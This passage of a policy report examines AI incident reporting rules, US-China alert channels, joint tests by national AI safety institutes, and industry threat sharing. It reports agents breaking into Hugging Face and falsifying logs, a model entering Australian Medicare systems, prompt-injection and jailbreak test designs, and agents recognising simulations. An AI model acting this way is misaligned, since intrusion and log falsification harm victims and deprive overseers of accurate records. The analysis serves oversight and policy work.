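| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

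The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and the Californian ones when it discovers or identifies the incident. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore report months after an incident and still be on time.

California's definition is also narrow. It includes loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if these cause death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a foreign ministry without injuring anyone would usually fall outside the definition.

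The two laws also differ on sharing reports abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects its confidentiality. SB 53 lets California's officials send reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but does not list foreign governments. A report from a Californian developer would thus have to go through the US federal government before it could reach the Chinese government. California may forward it but does not have to, and no published rule requires the federal government to pass it on.

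### The Medicare case

An incident in Australia shows that alerts can be delayed both before and after a company discovers a problem. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

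The government therefore heard about the incident 84 days after it happened. The delay has two parts:

time until notice = time until discovery + time from discovery to notice

Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on the exact discovery date in August, and notice took another 10 to 40 days. More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

The US-China channel would have made no difference, because Australia is not a party to it. If the model had entered a Chinese government service instead, the channel could have sped up only the message from Washington to Beijing, after OpenAI had told Washington.

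The Paris call addresses the time between discovery and notice, since OpenAI has promised early warnings. But the call came after the incident, and neither press list of signatories includes Australia. If Australia had signed, and OpenAI had warned it within five days of discovery, the period that the EU code sets for serious cybersecurity breaches, Australia would have known between 49 and 79 days after the access. That is 5 to 35 days sooner than it did, so most of the delay would have remained.

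The legal reporting duties would probably have added little. Under the EU code, any report would have gone to Brussels rather than Canberra, and it is debatable whether the code covered an unreleased model in an internal exercise. Under SB 53, the case would have been reportable only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Faster discovery would require developers to watch their own models more closely or website owners to spot intruders sooner. The companies that endorsed the Paris call agreed to monitor their systems closely, but an alert channel does not by itself improve detection.

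### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably been responsible.

If the event was reportable and the reporting period began when OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the EU code would have required a first report by 25 July and SB 53 by 4 August. By then Hugging Face had warned every government through its public statement. Because OpenAI was the last to find out, a reporting duty on developers could not have produced an earlier warning.

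An official alert could have added an explanation of the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack, that it happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, its security team would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders trying to hide what they were doing. Chinese officials could easily have taken this for an American operation. An alert on 20 July might have told them that it was an exercise gone wrong.

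But an attacker that had been caught might offer the same explanation. Chinese officials would want to know whether the agents had stopped when OpenAI shut them down, and whether the explanation matched the traces on the platform's own computers. The falsified logs could also lead a government to send an inaccurate alert in good faith, because a developer relies on logs to reconstruct what its agents did.

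### Is a modest channel worth having?

Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack. A channel would be useful even without much disclosure, if it only let an official in one capital ask an official in the other what was going on.

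Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Regular exchanges would also help each side judge the other's honesty. If Washington reported ten minor break-ins and Chinese security teams found matching traces each time, Beijing would have some reason to believe the eleventh report. Notices of quarry blasts under the test-ban treaty work in a similar way.

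Expectations for the talks were low even among people who favoured them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

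Martin-Bariteau's criticism of the Paris call applies to the US-China channel too. Both are voluntary, and the incentives to use them weaken as incidents become more serious. A government loses little by reporting a minor break-in. Reporting that one of its models had entered a rival's power grid would reveal a dangerous capability, might invite demands for compensation and could provoke retaliation. The government would also have to send the alert before it knew all the facts. It would still have a reason to report if it feared the rival might mistake the accident for an attack, but mainly when it expected the rival to notice the intrusion.

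Voluntary alerts are therefore weak evidence of compliance with an agreement. A month without an alert is as ambiguous as a lack of entries in the OECD's monitor, and it could also mean that a government knew of an incident and did not share it. To find out, the recipient would need its own source of information, such as records from its own networks or access to the developer's records.

The current US administration is unlikely to let the channel expand to provide such access. When the White House announced the dialogue, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

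## The international network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test what models can do, sometimes before release, whereas incident alerts cover what models have already done. Since November 2024, ten members have cooperated in an international network. They have run joint tests and agreed on guidance, but so far they have shared methods much more than findings about the most advanced models.

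### Ten members and a new name

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. China is not a member. The members agreed on four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Their mission statement describes a forum for technical experts, and the announcement doesn't mention inspections or any duty to hand over data.

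In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports. The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

The American member began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By late 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The latest name presumably results from President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super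 Intelligence'*, 2026). The institute still belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, and works on tests of AI models.

### A pilot with school arithmetic

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's freely available model Llama 3.1 405B on three public *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in many languages.

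The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They wanted to find out whether three teams testing the same model would get the same result. The table shows the scores from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

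F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first result was 6.5 percentage points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Once they aligned these settings, the three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

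The American team's score on SQuAD2.0 was 9.4 points above the British one because the Americans had spent extra time on instructions that would help the model do well. If a treaty banned the release of any model that scored above 80 on this benchmark, the American institute would report a violation, while the other two would find the same model compliant. The treaty would have to specify the instructions and the scoring software as well as the limit, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for instructions that brought out less of the model's ability.

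Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its step-by-step reasoning examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may have lowered the model's scores in languages other than English. The network therefore saw a need for native speakers.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The second exercise tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States.

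The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

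Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones in slightly different computing environments. Human annotators at each institute then judged the answers in one to three languages, using a common guide from Singapore. They found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

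The report calls the models "Model A" and "Model B" when it gives these scores. Readers know which two models the institutes tested but can't tell which one did worse.

A third language model also graded every answer so that the institutes could check how well its grades agreed with those of human annotators. It disagreed with them on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Often the disagreements were over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed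 to encourage the test.

These percentages measure disagreement, and the humans were not always right. Most languages had only a few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Agents that fail more often

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser and so do harm directly. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest to date. The United States is again not listed as a participant, although the cybersecurity tests used software that the American institute had written.

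Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were ordinary, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was accidentally risky, such as posting some tweets, one of which contained a password.

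One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. Both figures are far below those for conversation in the second exercise, but the models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

An agent could fail a task without doing harm, by refusing an ordinary request or being unable to use its tools properly, as happened in about 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks in English. An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. The Canadian institute found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, and suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following them in Farsi. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

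The two automated judges disagreed with the human annotators more often than the judge in the previous exercise did. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of the 156 tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin, so a fully automated test would usually have made the agents look safer.

Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with one agent and five times with the other. One of them created a false identity and applied for a social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. When an agent recognises a simulation, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do outside the test.

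The British institute led the second part, on hacking, and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also notes. They gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles from the benchmark Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. After running a common baseline, each institute changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) hardly helped.

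Raising the *temperature* setting, which makes a model's output more random, did reduce the success rate of one of the two models. The detailed analysis identifies it as Model E, but the summary names Model F. The summary probably swapped the labels, but a reader who doesn't know what the models are can't repeat the test to check. The chapters on fraud and leaks contain a similar discrepancy. The Canadian chapter gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, and the French chapter gives it as 60. Neither error matters much in a research report, but a three-point difference could decide a dispute over a treaty.

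### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in normal use, and set up the test accordingly
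- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow
- give uncertainty estimates and make the test conditions realistic
- take different languages and cultures into account

The joint tests show why most of the eight points matter, but all eight concern procedure. None establishes which capabilities are dangerous or what score should worry a government.

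The members left five questions open. They had not agreed on whether every test should rest on a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on what to prioritise when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it. The fifth question was what information to share, since a detailed account of how a tester drew out a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same.

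Individual institutes have since proposed answers. The French institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then asking what result would change that decision. The Canadian institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should share enough information for others to understand and trust their results. But it would have them withhold sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks and test questions about chemical or biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

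The network's first full guidance followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's initials, NAAIMES, is for independent testers who use existing benchmarks. It resolves the problem of the SQuAD2.0 scores by separating grading from prompting. Under the guidance, testers should always grade answers in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to find out the most it can do, because instructions that suit one model may hold another back. They should also compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

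The guidance warns that a model may score too high if its training data included the test questions, and recommends keeping the questions private. Under a treaty that limited capabilities, a model might instead score too low, because its developer would want a low score.

The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also leaves out *propensity*, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and how to interpret results. The network may later publish guidance on the omitted kinds of test, and it plans to pay particular attention to agents next.

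### Three classes of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the network. These two know more than the other institutes because leading AI companies are based in their countries. When sharing a piece of information would be useful, they would ask whether it could be commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could advance rivals' research or endanger national security. They would share the information by default if the answer to both questions is no, withhold it for now if there is a clear risk, and decide case by case if the answer is uncertain.

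| Class | Example | What the network's members have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases ("no brainers") | Testing software | Inspect (British) and Moonshot (Singaporean), which the joint tests used; common guidance |
| Grey area | Results of tests on models already released | Llama's scores by name; later scores under anonymous labels |
| High-trust information | Results of tests on a model before its release | Nothing from a joint test |

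The classes match the public record fairly well. The members have freely shared the material that is easy to share. They have also shared some of what Thurnherr places in the grey area, but in a form that reduces the risk. The models in the second exercise were already publicly available, and anonymous labels prevented a public ranking of their developers. The pilot named its model, Llama, but tested it on school arithmetic, where results are unlikely to be sensitive. How sensitive a test result is evidently depends on the subject of the test as well as its timing, and Thurnherr accepts that the categories need finer divisions.

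High-trust information also includes access to unreleased models, their weights, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Members may have exchanged some of this in private, but the reports on the joint tests contain no sign of it. A treaty body would need this kind of information most. Every member of the test-ban treaty receives the raw data from its monitoring stations. Thurnherr's scheme would keep the equivalent from most of the network's members, even though they are all on reasonably good terms.

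### What Britain and America do together

Thurnherr suggests that institutes might still share high-trust information with particular allies. The British and American governments signed an agreement in April 2024 to cooperate on testing. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

The US and UK institutes published their test results on 19 November 2024, the day before the network's first meeting. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, examining its biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safeguards. These risks were far more serious than anything measured by the arithmetic scores that both institutes, along with a third, gave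 the network that week.

The two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" rather than repeating each other's measurements as they had in the pilot. Each could draw on the other's findings, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence than if both had run the same test. They also published after the release, which puts the results in Thurnherr's grey area. Other governments could read them, but too late to raise concerns before Anthropic decided to release the model.

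Access of this kind depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop cooperating if an institute shares their information too widely. A company can accept testers from one or two friendly governments without accepting them from ten, let alone from a rival. (Developers also exchange some threat information directly with one another.) Even with access, an institute checking compliance with a treaty would have to confirm that the version of the model it tested was the one the company went on to use.

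Chinese testers could use the network's published guidance and software without joining the network. Because these materials reveal no company's secrets, they would be a natural starting point for the American-Chinese talks, which Bessent expected to compare ways of testing models before release.

### Did the new name narrow the mandate?

The renaming removed the word "safety", and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a change of mandate as well as name. One could object that the network has given up the more important half of its work. In 2024 its priorities included safety research and information sharing. The 2026 guidance is meant to support "trusted adoption" of AI and omits safeguards and propensity, which bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous.

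The members have given reasons for the change, though not as a reply to this objection. The UK government said the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology, and that public trust depended on it. UK AISI expects agreement between the institutes to make their evaluations more comparable. On this view, comparable measurement has to come first. The pilot supports this, because institutes whose results differ by nine points on a reading test are unlikely to agree on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

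The network's work also changed less than its new name implies. The pilot's organisers said in 2024 that they were studying methods, not seeking new safety findings, and the reports on the next two exercises repeated this. The United States was absent from those two exercises, which took place before the renaming.

The objection is stronger for interpretation. The network made common approaches to interpreting tests one of its original priorities, but its first guidance does not cover interpretation. Two governments could follow that guidance exactly, get the same score for a model, and still disagree about whether the model broke an agreement.

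## Threat and capability information shared among AI developers

AI developers share information about attacks and dangerous capabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A treaty body would want much of this information, but the companies publish very little about the exchange, and no government takes part in it.

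### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
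- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The announcement does not name the signatories. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

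Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds that a way of phrasing questions gets the company's model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic can send the wording to the other five companies, which can try it on their own models and fix any that respond the same way. The brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The list does not include passing another member's information to a government.

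### What the companies have exchanged

In February 2026 the Forum's report *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* described the first year of the exchange. The Forum had written rules for handling all three categories and built a confidential exchange system. Members had used the system to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also produced guidance and test questions for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are *dual-use*, meaning they could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

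The issue brief adds that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but does not describe any of them. An outsider cannot tell from these documents how many jailbreaks the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how quickly the recipients fixed the problems.

Reports on the Forum's best-known project show how hard the exchange is to judge from outside. The project concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. In April 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information on such copying through the Forum, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

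Sharing should help because a copier can spread its queries across several companies. Suppose three companies each investigate any customer that sends more than 10,000 suspicious queries a day, and a copier sends 8,000 to each. None of them would investigate, although together they received 24,000. They could connect the queries by comparing network addresses or hashes of the queries, which are short codes that are the same whenever the text is the same but do not reveal what it says.

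The companies seem to have made less progress than the April headlines implied. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of concerns about competition law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, supports a bill to remove those concerns, and its authors helped shape the bill.

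### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's issue brief distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it.

| Activity | Timing | Direction | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Several directions | Companies, researchers, governments |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, by a deadline | Usually from a company to an authority | Regulators and oversight bodies |
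| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | Depends on the case | The company's own teams and those affected |

The March 2025 agreement is a form of information sharing, but it does not include researchers or governments. The Frontier Model Forum said in slides for a NIST workshop, held two days after the brief came out, that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

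If someone used the pathogen jailbreak to cause an outbreak, the developer would have to contain the damage and might have to report it under the EU's or California's rules. The Forum does not want the companies' earlier exchange about the flaw to create a reporting duty too. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements, and it recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs of trouble. Under this approach, a government would hear about the outbreak but might never learn that the companies had discussed the flaw months before.

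### Why companies hold back

Rivals that discuss their products risk breaking competition law (antitrust law in the United States), and the degree of risk depends on what they discuss. In 2014 the two federal agencies that enforce the law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical details such as attack signatures. The statement does not necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

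By that standard, information about most vulnerabilities and threats is probably safe to share. Information about capabilities of concern is riskier to share, because a company that describes what its unreleased model can do also shows its rivals how far it has progressed. An agreement to delay a release would be riskier still, because a court might treat it as a restriction on output, which can be illegal whatever the companies' reasons.

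Some people dispute whether antitrust law itself is the obstacle. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company needed no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, also argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Just Security replies that legal uncertainty is enough to deter companies. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and an official opinion on a particular plan can take months. Both views can be correct, since sharing a jailbreak may well be legal, but researchers will share fewer if a lawyer has to approve each one.

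Concerns about trade secrets and liability also make developers cautious about sharing information. An account of how a safeguard failed could show rivals how the safeguard works, and might help someone suing the developer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists both among the risks of agreements to slow AI development, and detailed exchanges about safety could carry the same risks. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but does not explain how.

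The exchange also leaves out much of the industry. Just Security points out that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, nor are any startups or smaller developers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members either. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies but did not name any. Chinese companies are unlikely candidates while members use the Forum to look for copying by Chinese developers.

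### A bill and a clearinghouse

In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat from each chamber of the US Congress introduced a bill to protect this kind of sharing. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks, including model theft, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. If someone challenged the exchange in court, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes.

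The bill also covers threatening AI projects in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including hidden ones that "attempt to evade detection or verification". American developers could therefore pool evidence that a Chinese company was secretly breaking a treaty. For example, their query logs might show that the company was collecting their models' outputs on a large scale to train a new model. Such logs could be a rare source of information about Chinese training runs. But the accusers would be the company's competitors, and Beijing would have no obvious way to check their claim.

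The bill would make sharing legally safer for the companies, but they would not have to tell their own government what they had exchanged. A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), says they must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, but the bill itself requires notice only when they agree to delay or limit the development, use or release of AI. Officials could use the notice only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies, so they could not pass it to a treaty body.

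The proposed exemption's prospects were uncertain at the end of 2026. In September, NDTV Profit reported, citing an unnamed source, that it had become part of the annual defence bill. The same article quotes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, saying he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. Congress had still not settled the defence bill on 1 December, when the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) came out. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress takes over in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

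A national centre for sharing information about AI threats has made less visible progress. A private organisation in Florida announced one in October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). The federal government's closest equivalent is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it set up in summer 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily report flaws that AI models have found in other software, and Gold Eagle checks the reports and coordinates repairs. The Forum, by contrast, covers flaws and dangerous abilities in the AI models themselves.

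In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published a guide inviting companies to email details of AI security incidents and vulnerabilities to a group of federal, international and industry partners, according to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025). The Forum's members signed their own agreement two months later.

### What happened in cybersecurity

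The Forum's exchange resembles the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that banks, power companies and other American industries run for cybersecurity. Members warn one another about attacks and share the technical traces the attacks leave. They have good reason to contribute, because criminals who attack one bank often try the same method on the next. They also give away little of commercial value, since knowing a hostile network address does not help a bank win its rivals' customers.

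The Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies were reluctant to share threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. Reassurance from the agencies could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, which protects companies when they exchange this information with one another or voluntarily give it to the federal government.

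The evidence on how government involvement affected information sharing is indirect. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that in November 2026, 35 business associations asked Congress to extend the law for ten years and said its liability protections encouraged companies to share. They probably would not have done so if sharing with the government had deterred their members. But their letter does not show how much companies share, and some evidently still hold back. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force was discussing that same month how to get infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

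The protection is also temporary. The law was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul would accept a long-term renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

AI developers have another reason for caution, because a developer that reports a worrying capability is describing its own product, and a government that learned of it might delay the release. A bank that reports a break-in is usually the victim, and the information is mostly about somebody else. The legal protection that was enough to make banks share may therefore not be enough for AI developers.

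### Candour and evidence

The Forum argues that companies speak openly because they trust one another to keep the information confidential and use it only for safety. This argument is most convincing for vulnerabilities, because each additional recipient makes a working jailbreak more likely to leak. An inspector checking a cap on training compute would not need the details of a jailbreak anyway.

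The argument is weaker for capabilities of concern, because governments would have to check them if a treaty limited what models could do. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand the risks. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) welcomed the companies' cooperation against Chinese copying but thought it would need more explicit government oversight to go further.

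Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will be candid either. AI companies disclosed cases of escaped agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but CNA reports that some of these came out only after independent researchers had discovered them. It is unclear whether the companies had told one another sooner.

The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

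The Forum could publish some figures without revealing secrets, such as how many vulnerabilities each company had shared and how long the others took to fix them. These figures would still be self-reported, but at least one rival would also have a record of anything a company shared. An inspector with access to both companies' records could compare what one claimed to have sent with what the other had received. This would expose a false entry, but not a dangerous capability that a company had kept to itself.

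## Compute reporting under US Executive Order 14110, and the EU rule still in force

Developers exchange information with one another voluntarily, without government involvement. In 2024 the United States also required developers to report to the government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs, large groups of chips and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The European Union has a narrower rule, which still applies.

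### What the order required

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under section 4.2, published in the Federal Register (2023), companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

- the training they were carrying out or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
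- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and what the company had done about any problems

NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

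Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of connected machines) to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included cloud companies that rented out chips but didn't train large models themselves.

The order let the Commerce Department set the thresholds for reporting, and supplied temporary ones in the meantime.

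| What had to be reported | Temporary threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

The order required reports on both training runs and clusters, so officials could check one against the other. Suppose a company had reported a cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and a ten-day training run on it that used 10^26 operations. The run would have needed 116 per cent of the cluster's maximum speed, so at least one of the reports had to be wrong. A company could still have falsified both reports consistently, but a false cluster report is riskier than a false training report because the chip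 seller and the power utility also have records.

### The thresholds in chips and days

At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, the cluster threshold corresponds to:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s

If a training run achieves 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of this size reaches the model threshold in:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The order did not specify a precision, however. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half the speed, so a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold at that precision. It would still take 29 days to complete 10^26 operations, because its total speed is the same, but 50,500 H100s would need 58 days in 16-bit arithmetic.

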